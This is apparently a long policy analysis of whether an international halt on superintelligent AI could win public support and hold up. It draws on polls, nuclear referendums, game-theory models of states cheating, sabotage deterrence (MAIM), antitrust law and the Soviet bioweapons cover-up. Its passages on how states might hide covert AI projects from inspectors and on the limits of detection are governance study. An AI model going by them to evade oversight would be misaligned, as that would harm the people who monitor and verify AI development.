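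Americans like the idea of leading in AI, but they differ in how much they care about it. Gallup found that 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. When the Pew Research Center (2026) offered more levels of importance in June, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important and 22 percent called it not too important or not at all important. Among Pew respondents who named a leader, three times as many named China as the United States, although most specialists think the United States is ahead. People who believe America is behind may fear a halt more than they need to.

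Americans care more about keeping AI under control than about competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A joint halt would let voters have both, provided that they trusted the inspections. These polls asked about an American slowdown that China might exploit, so they probably understate support for a halt that China had joined and overstate support for one that China might secretly break.

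### Opinion in other countries

British opinion looks much like American opinion. In January 2025, a YouGov poll for ControlAI found that 60 percent of British adults favored banning the development of AI smarter than humans. An even larger majority wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. As in the United States, the sponsor wanted a ban, and respondents could support both measures.

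Comparable evidence from China is scarce. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese sample leaned toward educated people in cities, and people living under censorship may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Even so, a 44-point gap makes it unlikely that Chinese citizens are pressing their government to stop.

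People who fear AI do not always want to restrain it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in how deadly they were and how much humans controlled them. As the researchers expected, people who thought AI beneficial were much more supportive of these uses, but they were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. This may be because people who consider a technology dangerous want their own army to have it before an enemy does. Warning the public about superintelligence could therefore increase support for a national project to build it.

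Public pressure can influence the Chinese government, which dropped most of its COVID restrictions soon after street protests in November 2022. But Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, and an American government could not assume that the public there would punish a leader who broke an agreement.

### How Austria kept a finished reactor shut

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) acknowledges that concern about AI does not automatically change policy, but it cites the quick political response to experts' warnings as encouraging. That response included the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not commit to limiting development. Two votes on nuclear technology are a better guide to when public approval has real effects.

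By 1978 Austria had finished its first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf, and engineers needed only permission to start it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted the plant but faced a growing protest movement, so he put the law authorizing it to a referendum, which he expected to win. On November 5, voters rejected the law by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, a margin of less than one percent of the votes cast.

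He had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and some conservatives seem to have voted no hoping to get rid of him. He accepted the result and stayed in office. In December, parliament unanimously banned nuclear power stations unless voters approved one in a referendum. The owners kept the Zwentendorf reactor, which has never run, in working order for several years in case the ban was lifted. A last attempt in parliament to lift it failed in 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster a year later ended the debate.

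This small majority, which included votes cast for unrelated reasons, was enough because the referendum was legally binding and the law could not take effect without a yes vote. Austrians could also see that the plant was not producing electricity. Austria lost little by stopping alone, since it could burn coal or import power and no rival gained a military advantage.

The vote did less to protect Austrians from nuclear accidents, because reactors operate across the border in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, where Austrians have no vote. A country that banned superintelligence by itself would face a worse version of this problem, because distance would not protect it from a system that could act over the internet.

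### How the nuclear freeze won votes but not a freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze won far more votes. In 1980 the defense researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on both sides. This proposal for conditional restraint became a mass movement, and in June 1982 roughly a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York.

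That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and nine approved it. Wisconsin did so in September, followed in November by California, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon and Rhode Island. Only Arizona voted no. About 18 million Americans voted, roughly 60 percent of them in favor. The closest victory was in California, 52 percent to 48, after the Reagan administration campaigned against the measure there.

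All of these votes were advisory. California's measure, for example, required the governor to send the president a letter. The House of Representatives had rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained more than two dozen House seats in November, and in May 1983 the House passed a version by 278 to 149. That resolution had no legal force either, and in October the Senate set its own version aside by 58 to 40. President Reagan, who argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported one.

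Public support also depended on conditions that the ballot did not test. In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, about seven in ten Americans favored a freeze. Most turned against it when asked to suppose that it would leave the Soviet Union stronger, or that either side could cheat without detection. The question about undetected cheating is probably the most important one pollsters could ask about an AI halt, but none of the AI polls above included it.

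Some historians think the campaign still pushed Reagan toward the negotiations that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, while others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev or to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. Even if the campaign did push him, the treaty came five years after voters asked for an immediate freeze, and it covered only one class of missiles. Both countries kept building other weapons during those five years.

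A vote on AI in the United States would resemble the freeze votes much more than the Austrian one. The country has no national referendum, and only the president can negotiate with China. But states can pass binding laws, and California voters can do so themselves by ballot initiative. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered there, so a California law could affect them directly, unless they moved the work or Congress overrode the law. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16 percent of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI, so an override would be unpopular.

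### AI in the 2026 elections

Until recently, few voters cared enough about AI for it to decide their vote. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, in The Argument magazine, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought this likely and did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

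The title makes voters sound more careless than they probably are. A voter may think extinction is decades away or that no candidate could prevent it. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute, 67 percent expected developers to build superhuman AI, and only 23 percent thought something would prevent it. People who see no way to stop a danger may reasonably base their vote on other issues, such as rent.

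By the autumn AI had become a much larger issue, but often for local reasons. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Proceed with Caution* that voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March, 49 percent of citizens opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them. Data centers became a prominent issue in major races. William Lawrence, who won a Democratic nomination for the House in Michigan partly by opposing them, called for a pause on data center construction and AI model development.

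This gives supporters of a halt some allies. A town that blocks a data center because of electricity bills also makes it a little harder to build the next model. But supporters of a halt could easily lose these allies. When the AI Policy Institute offered likely voters a choice between a ban on local data centers and data centers with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative included safety rules and job protections.

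Days before the 2026 midterms, Mousicos (2026) suggested in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that fears about AI might help decide who controlled Congress. After the election, Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favored safety did well. WilmerHale, a law firm, predicted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that AI would top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

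Democrats therefore cannot easily claim that the country elected them to halt AI. They can say that voters want regulation, which polls consistently support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 percent in February to 68 percent in July. A majority of Republicans agreed. But voters have not settled on who should regulate it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

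The freeze campaign was in a similar position after the 1982 elections, with a friendlier House but a president who had not changed his mind. Supporters of an AI halt may have more time than the freeze campaigners did, because every serious AI accident will put the subject back in the news. But their task is harder, because a halt has to last. Voters who accept one when they are frightened would have to keep accepting it through years without accidents, even though the halt would be part of the reason there were none.

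### What voters cannot check

If Congress passed a halt and the president signed it, voters could check some of the results. They could see whether companies were still putting new frontier models on sale, and thousands of engineers would be free to say what they were now working on. But voters could not see inside a classified program run by the military or an intelligence agency. The US government publishes its total intelligence spending each year but does not disclose most of what the money buys.

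Elected representatives can find out more than the public can, but they may be unable to share it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from telling the public. Americans learned the truth that June because Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents to journalists.

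The polls do not show what voters would think of a secret government AI project. In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette found that 58 percent of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. But someone could distrust AI companies, as about three quarters of Americans do, and still want the government to build such a system in case China does. Officials could persuade themselves, without ever having to ask, that the public would approve of a covert project if it knew about it.

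Arland's voters might approve a halt by two to one, and its government might shut down every commercial training run while keeping a small project at a military base in case Corvia cheats. The vote would have been honest, and most of the ministers who campaigned for it might not know about the project. Corvia's intelligence service would know this was possible, so it would learn very little from the vote about whether Arland had stopped.

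A law could reduce the problem by applying the halt explicitly to military and intelligence agencies. It could also give an independent inspector with the necessary security clearance the right to enter any government computing site, and protect employees who reported violations. Majorities in both parties already support whistleblower protection for people who work at AI companies. But voters would still have to take the inspector's word for what was inside, and a foreign government would want to send its own inspectors.

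## What a state or company gains by continuing while others stop

A government might keep its promise to halt AI development even without inspectors if it thought breaking the promise would do it more harm than good. That judgment depends mostly on how dangerous it believes the technology is and how much it expects to gain by finishing first.

### When stopping is the better choice

People who think no country can afford to stop usually describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which continuing is the better choice whatever the other country does. In a stag hunt, like Carlsmith's example earlier, continuing is better only if the other country also continues.

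An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how dangerous AI has to be before a state would rather stop than continue alone. Suppose Arland has stopped and Corvia has not, so Corvia will either win the race or lose control of its AI. If losing control would be nine times as bad for Corvia as winning would be good, Corvia breaks even at a 10 percent chance of losing control, because a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 offsets a 10 percent chance of losing 9. Above 10 percent, Corvia would rather stop too. If losing control were only as bad as winning is good, the break-even point would be 50 percent.

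If Arland has stopped, Corvia can't lose the race to it, so how much Corvia would hate to lose makes no difference. But the more Corvia would hate to lose, the surer it must be that Arland has actually stopped.

Each government makes this calculation using its own estimate of the danger. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, but Trump, who dismisses the danger, would see a prisoner's dilemma. If one government sees a prisoner's dilemma, its rival has no reason to stop either, even if the rival worries about the danger.

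Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for a choice of speed. Writing for RAND, an American research organization, they imagine two countries that can develop AI at a normal pace or at a faster one that neglects safety. One of them will develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Finishing first is worth A, finishing second is worth B, and both countries pay a cost c if either speeds up. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other speeds up has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

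(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by speeding up alone. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, speeding up raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 12. Both countries will speed up if they put the shared cost below 12. If they put it higher, each will keep to the normal pace as long as the other does. Neither country stops in this model, so it fits Amodei's speed limits better than a halt. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) models a race in which dangers accumulate over time and finds that they could make cooperation possible.

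A country's position in the race also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two of whose seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, models racing as carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing as carrying none. In one case, two countries are level, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, both countries then race if they consider catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced.

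Now suppose Arland has a lead that would win it an even race 88 percent of the time, and both governments consider catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good. Arland pauses whatever Corvia does, because it will probably win anyway. Corvia races, because Arland's caution gives it a chance to overtake. Corvia would stop only if it considered catastrophe at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. In this example, a pause is a slower, safer race that one country still wins. Even so, it suggests that a country that is behind must fear catastrophe much more than the leader does before it will stop. If so, China would be harder to convince than the United States.

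In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind. They also responded to what their opponents had done in the previous round. We can't infer from a laboratory game how presidents would behave, but the results suggest that the temptation to develop AI unsafely comes partly from being behind and not only from a taste for risk.

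### How likely detection has to be

Suppose Corvia has signed a halt and is deciding whether to start a covert project. Give honest stopping a value of 0, a secret success 10 and detection −20, because Corvia would face sanctions and Arland would resume its own training. If p is the chance that somebody detects the project, cheating is worth on average

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p.

This is more than 0, so cheating pays, if p is below one third.

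If an undetected project also has a 5 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −100, its average value falls by 5, to 5. Cheating is then worth 5 − 25p, so it is worthwhile only if p is below one fifth. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, an undetected project is worth nothing on average, so cheating is never worthwhile if there is any chance of detection.

These results assume that whoever detects the project stops it before it can cause a catastrophe, and that Corvia receives its gain of 10 before any catastrophe strikes. If the catastrophe came first, the 5 percent risk would lower the threshold from 20 percent to about 18 percent, and with a 10 percent risk Corvia would expect to lose by cheating even if it had no chance of being detected. Because the numbers are invented, they can't be used to predict whether a real government would cheat, but they can be used to compare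 ways to discourage it.

| What changes in the example | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| A 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% |
| A 10% chance of catastrophe | 0% |
| Detection costs 40 instead of 20 | 20% |
| Honest stopping is worth 4 instead of 0 | 20% |
| Secret success is worth 4 instead of 10 | 17% |
| A 10% chance of catastrophe, and Arland is cheating too | 50% |

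Doubling the penalty has the same effect as rewarding honest countries with a benefit worth 4, such as access to chips. Great powers are hard to punish, so rewards may be more practical.

A country would also gain less by secretly exceeding a limit on the speed of AI development than by secretly breaking a halt. According to ABC News, Amodei argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". But inspectors would probably find it harder to tell fast training from slow training than to tell whether training had stopped, so cheating might also be harder to detect.

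The last row of the table shows the most worrying case, in which Corvia is convinced that Arland has a covert project that will succeed unless Corvia finishes first. Arland's success would be worth −10 to Corvia and carry the same 10 percent risk of catastrophe, so honest stopping is now worth −20. The risk that ruled out cheating on an honest rival now also counts against stopping. An undetected project is still worth 0 on average if it beats Arland's, but a detected one is worth −40 because Corvia incurs the penalty and Arland wins as well. Corvia therefore gains by cheating if the chance of detection is below one half.

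Inspections are useful to a country that has nothing to hide because they reassure its rival, which then has less reason to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that many of the tools for such checks are still unbuilt or untested.

Governments also make this decision more than once. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let each country respond to cheating by permanently speeding up its own development. Cooperation can then last if countries gain more in the meantime from steady development than from a reckless race, and if artificial general intelligence is still a long way off. A country that cheats and expects to succeed within months has little reason to fear retaliation that would take years to harm it. A halt would therefore be easiest to maintain while superintelligence seemed distant, but governments would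 also see the least need for a halt then.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Each team draws a skill level at random and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

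The teams may also dislike one another. Their enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind which of them succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If skill varies between 0 and 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
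| Only its own skill | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 23% | 67% |

As expected, more teams and greater enmity make a disaster more likely, but so does knowing how skilled the teams are. A leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to think that a little less safety will win it the race, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's skill has no particular reason to think so. At an enmity of 1, a leader only 0.3 ahead cuts its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can still be completely safe.

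However, if the teams are not very hostile and skill matters little, it can be safer for each team to know every team's skill than to know only its own.

In the model, the danger rises when teams know how advanced their rivals are. This is not an argument against inspections, because the model's teams all race and cannot agree to stop, and inspectors who only count chips would not learn how advanced a rival is. But if Arland discovered a covert project that was nearly finished, it might abandon its own precautions to catch up.

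Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret can also prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. It also cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programs could afford frontier training, so five teams is a more realistic number than 72, but the model's results are still alarming with five.

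### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to deter dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

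A rival could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and then bomb data centers or threaten targets unrelated to AI. To limit escalation, governments would discuss the rules with each other and build large data centers away from cities. They would not have to trust one another, since each would be acting to protect itself.

Corvia would lose more if its covert project were detected, because other states could sabotage it. States have sabotaged weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. The results were mixed, since North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

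The most serious objection is that nobody can sabotage a project they do not know about. If the chance of detection were only 5 percent, the penalty would have to be 190 rather than 20 to cancel Corvia's expected gain from cheating. The threat of sabotage may also make detection less likely, because a government that expects an attack on its data centers has an extra reason to hide them, even if it is doing nothing wrong.

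The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why such projects would be hard to detect. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress may depend as much on better algorithms. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials because the company had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Work may also be spread over many laboratories, and a government could publish false information to make its progress look slower.

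A false alarm could start a war. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was about to build superintelligence, and attack, which would give China strong reason to retaliate.

Hendrycks has suggested that sabotage should begin when a country sets thousands of AI systems to work on fully automated AI research. MIRI, which wants a ban enforced by treaty, replies in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that foreign governments could not reliably see this happening, and that it might leave them too little time to respond. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the threat of attack to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI points out that a government would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

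Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can go back to one from before an attack. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI would rather forbid activities that outsiders can see much earlier, such as making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place.

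Better defenses against hackers might not make the world safer. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other quiet sabotage, governments could deter them only by threatening missile strikes.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They are probably right, so governments should prepare for sabotage whether or not they approve of it. But sabotage would work best against large, visible projects, and nobody could target the three thousand chips in Corvia's weather center without first finding them.

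### What a company loses by stopping

A company that stops while its competitors continue can lose customers to better models within months. It still has to pay for the data centers it has ordered, and its investors put in money expecting growth. OpenAI said in September that it would not list on the stock market in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. This suggests a company can give up some money for safety, but postponing a listing costs much less than postponing its next model.

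Employees can push a company to continue or to stop. Many hold shares, so they have a financial reason to want it to continue, and those who want to build the most advanced systems can leave a company that has stopped for one that hasn't. Managers also urge them to hurry, and Abraham and colleagues recount that Google's cofounder Sergey Brin urged its AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race. But employees can resign in protest or report a violation, and a company cannot run a covert project without them.

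A company also bears less of the harm than a state does. If its AI causes a disaster abroad, the victims can recover no more than the company and its insurers can pay. Suppose a company faces the same choice as Corvia, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but counts only a tenth of the damage as its own loss. The risk of catastrophe then lowers the value of an undetected project by only 1, and cheating is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 31 percent, whereas for Corvia it was never worthwhile. This does not hold for human extinction, which would kill the shareholders too.

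A company has less use for a secret model than a government does. An army can benefit from an AI system that nobody else knows about, but a company eventually has to sell something. It could pass the model off as a small update to an old one or use it for research until the halt ended, but it would risk prosecution in its own country. Such cheating would be hardest to prevent if the company's own government wanted it.

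Customers could change these incentives by leaving careless companies. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) assumes they do, so a developer whose neglect of safety comes to light earns nothing in that round of the race. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that AI companies could measure success as airlines do, by running on time without crashing. But airline passengers have more reason to avoid a careless company, because they risk their own lives. Most of the danger from an unsafe AI model falls on people other than the customer, who might well stay with a careless company if its model were better.

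Companies can do more to cooperate by building trust among themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that greater trust makes cooperation more likely, and that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, which is an easier problem. Companies that compete every few months have many chances to reward or punish each other. But to build trust, they would have to discuss their plans, which is risky under American law.

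### Whether companies may agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Price fixing is the best-known violation, but an agreement to sell worse products than competition would produce can also be illegal. A company may slow down for safety on its own, but if four competitors agree to do so together, their customers can ask a court whether they have formed a cartel.

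On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They say the companies reached this agreement largely on September 12, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly backed Amodei's essay.

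The complaint also cites the July staff petition as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers object to what they call "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability", not to safety measures as such. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

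The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement on the public evidence. American courts require more than proof that competitors did or said similar things, and praising an essay is not a promise to delay a product. The case would be much stronger against the common limits that Amodei and Pachocki want.

Courts might strike down an agreement on such limits even if the companies meant well. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would only be setting a safety standard, which courts sometimes allow, but they would still be taking a considerable legal risk.

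In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies, or at least to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Both can be right, because each company can already admit outside evaluators or publish test results on its own, but agreeing on a shared limit is much riskier.

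A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would help only a little, because customers could still sue. Congress could protect the companies from these suits, but a broad exemption might let them agree on prices or shut out smaller competitors in the name of safety. A law ordering every frontier company to slow down would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need to make a deal with each other.

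## Why governments have kept refusals secret, and how they came to light

The Soviet biological weapons program is the largest known case of a government secretly breaking a weapons ban. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against germ weapons in 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a huge expansion of the program, and did not admit to the program for 20 years. Historians know the story fairly well because some of the scientists talked and a Kremlin official kept his papers. Several countries have also hidden work on nuclear weapons.

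### A ban without inspectors

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program. He did not require the Soviet Union to do the same, but the United States gave up little by acting alone. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government, explains in PBS's *Plague War* that the advisers saw no reason to pioneer a weapon others could copy when the United States could already destroy whole countries with nuclear weapons. According to Meselson, they never called germ weapons ineffective.

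Britain had proposed a treaty that July. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that the two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for inspections. Leitenberg, a University of Maryland researcher, also coauthored an 890-page history of the Soviet program.

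The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. When the Soviet Union ratified it, Soviet officials declared that the country had no biological weapons. Nobody had the right to check, so a country that cheated was unlikely to be caught.

### How the Soviet program grew

The Central Committee of the Communist Party approved the expansion at the end of 1971. The idea came largely from scientists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with Western genetic engineering and knew that the military could pay for it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) repeats a remark attributed to Ovchinnikov that the party would not fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all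 the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered him the most influential person behind the decision.

By the 1980s the program had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of its factories were ready to produce thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. Many of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical organization.

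Leitenberg's slides, published by CISSM (2013), a security research center at his university, describe how the cover worked. Officials told local people that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 percent of the work really was civilian. They told most of the staff that the rest was defensive, which the treaty allowed. Only people with a special clearance officially learned that it was for attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 employees, 30 people had that clearance.

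Others must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, said, in effect, that only a baby could have failed to understand. But they had little to gain by asking. The secret police had two departments in every institute. When *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force, it left out the articles containing the ban.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, carried two identity documents, one as a civilian and one showing his army rank. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax and a plan to load germs onto intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence that such a warhead existed, and a skeptic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2007) complained that some of Alibek's claims turned out to be secondhand. Alibek is more reliable on how Biopreparat was organized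 than on what the military planned to do with its products.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military biological plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet foreign ministry replied that the protests were harming the Biological Weapons Convention and destroying détente. A senior Soviet health official later defended the meat story to members of the convention in Geneva and to audiences in the United States, where some prominent scientists found it plausible.

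After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, a pattern that tainted meat could not explain.

Western governments therefore had good reason to be suspicious from about 1980, but they could not prove anything for more than a decade. The accident killed dozens of people in a large city, yet a mediocre cover story kept the question open because outsiders could not visit the site.

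### Whether Moscow thought the American halt was a trick

Soviet officials often behaved as if Nixon had lied. In August 1972, the health minister led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and complained that the visit was superficial. Although the American government had let reporters watch it destroy its weapons, every scientist in the Soviet program had to attend briefings where secret police officers said the Americans were still making biological weapons.

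The United States had helped spread this story. From 1965, the FBI and the Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. Neither the White House nor the CIA seems to have known about the deception until early 1971. The messages had stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet leadership approved its expansion.

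Leitenberg and Zilinskas gave the false messages some weight in their 2012 history. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they thought Soviet officials had increased anthrax production partly because those officials wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the messages had not affected the decision to break the treaty. The two views are compatible if the messages influenced how much anthrax the program made but not whether the program existed.

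Leitenberg relies on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers that never mention the American messages. The papers are weak evidence on this point, because they date from 1986 to 1992 and the decision was made in 1971. It is more telling that Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the supposed American program. Alibek, quoted in The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul*, concluded that the most senior officials must have known there was no serious American program after 1969. Zilinskas agrees that the heads of the intelligence services probably knew, but he doubts that they told everyone else. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength so the generals could get money for new weapons.

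The records of the 1971 decision are still secret, so nobody can be sure. Most likely, a few people at the top knew or strongly suspected that the Americans had stopped and saw a chance to get ahead, while many others sincerely believed that they were keeping up. Alibek believed this until December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that they were no longer in use.

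A country that stops AI development first therefore can't assume its rivals will believe it, even if it stops completely. The rivals' intelligence services may benefit from saying that the country is still developing AI, and its own agencies may foolishly help them.

### Two defectors and a long denial

In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a program far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. The British told the Americans. Five weeks later, President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta but did not mention the program.

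Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes Kremlin papers that show them arguing about what to do. In January 1990, the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the country's claims that it had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the suggestion the next day.

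The American and British ambassadors protested privately on May 14, 1990. When Alibek brought the official reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true". In June, Gorbachev answered Margaret Thatcher vaguely: "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction" (quoted in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2011). In August, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still told the American secretary of state that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times by July 1991, but the program was not closed.

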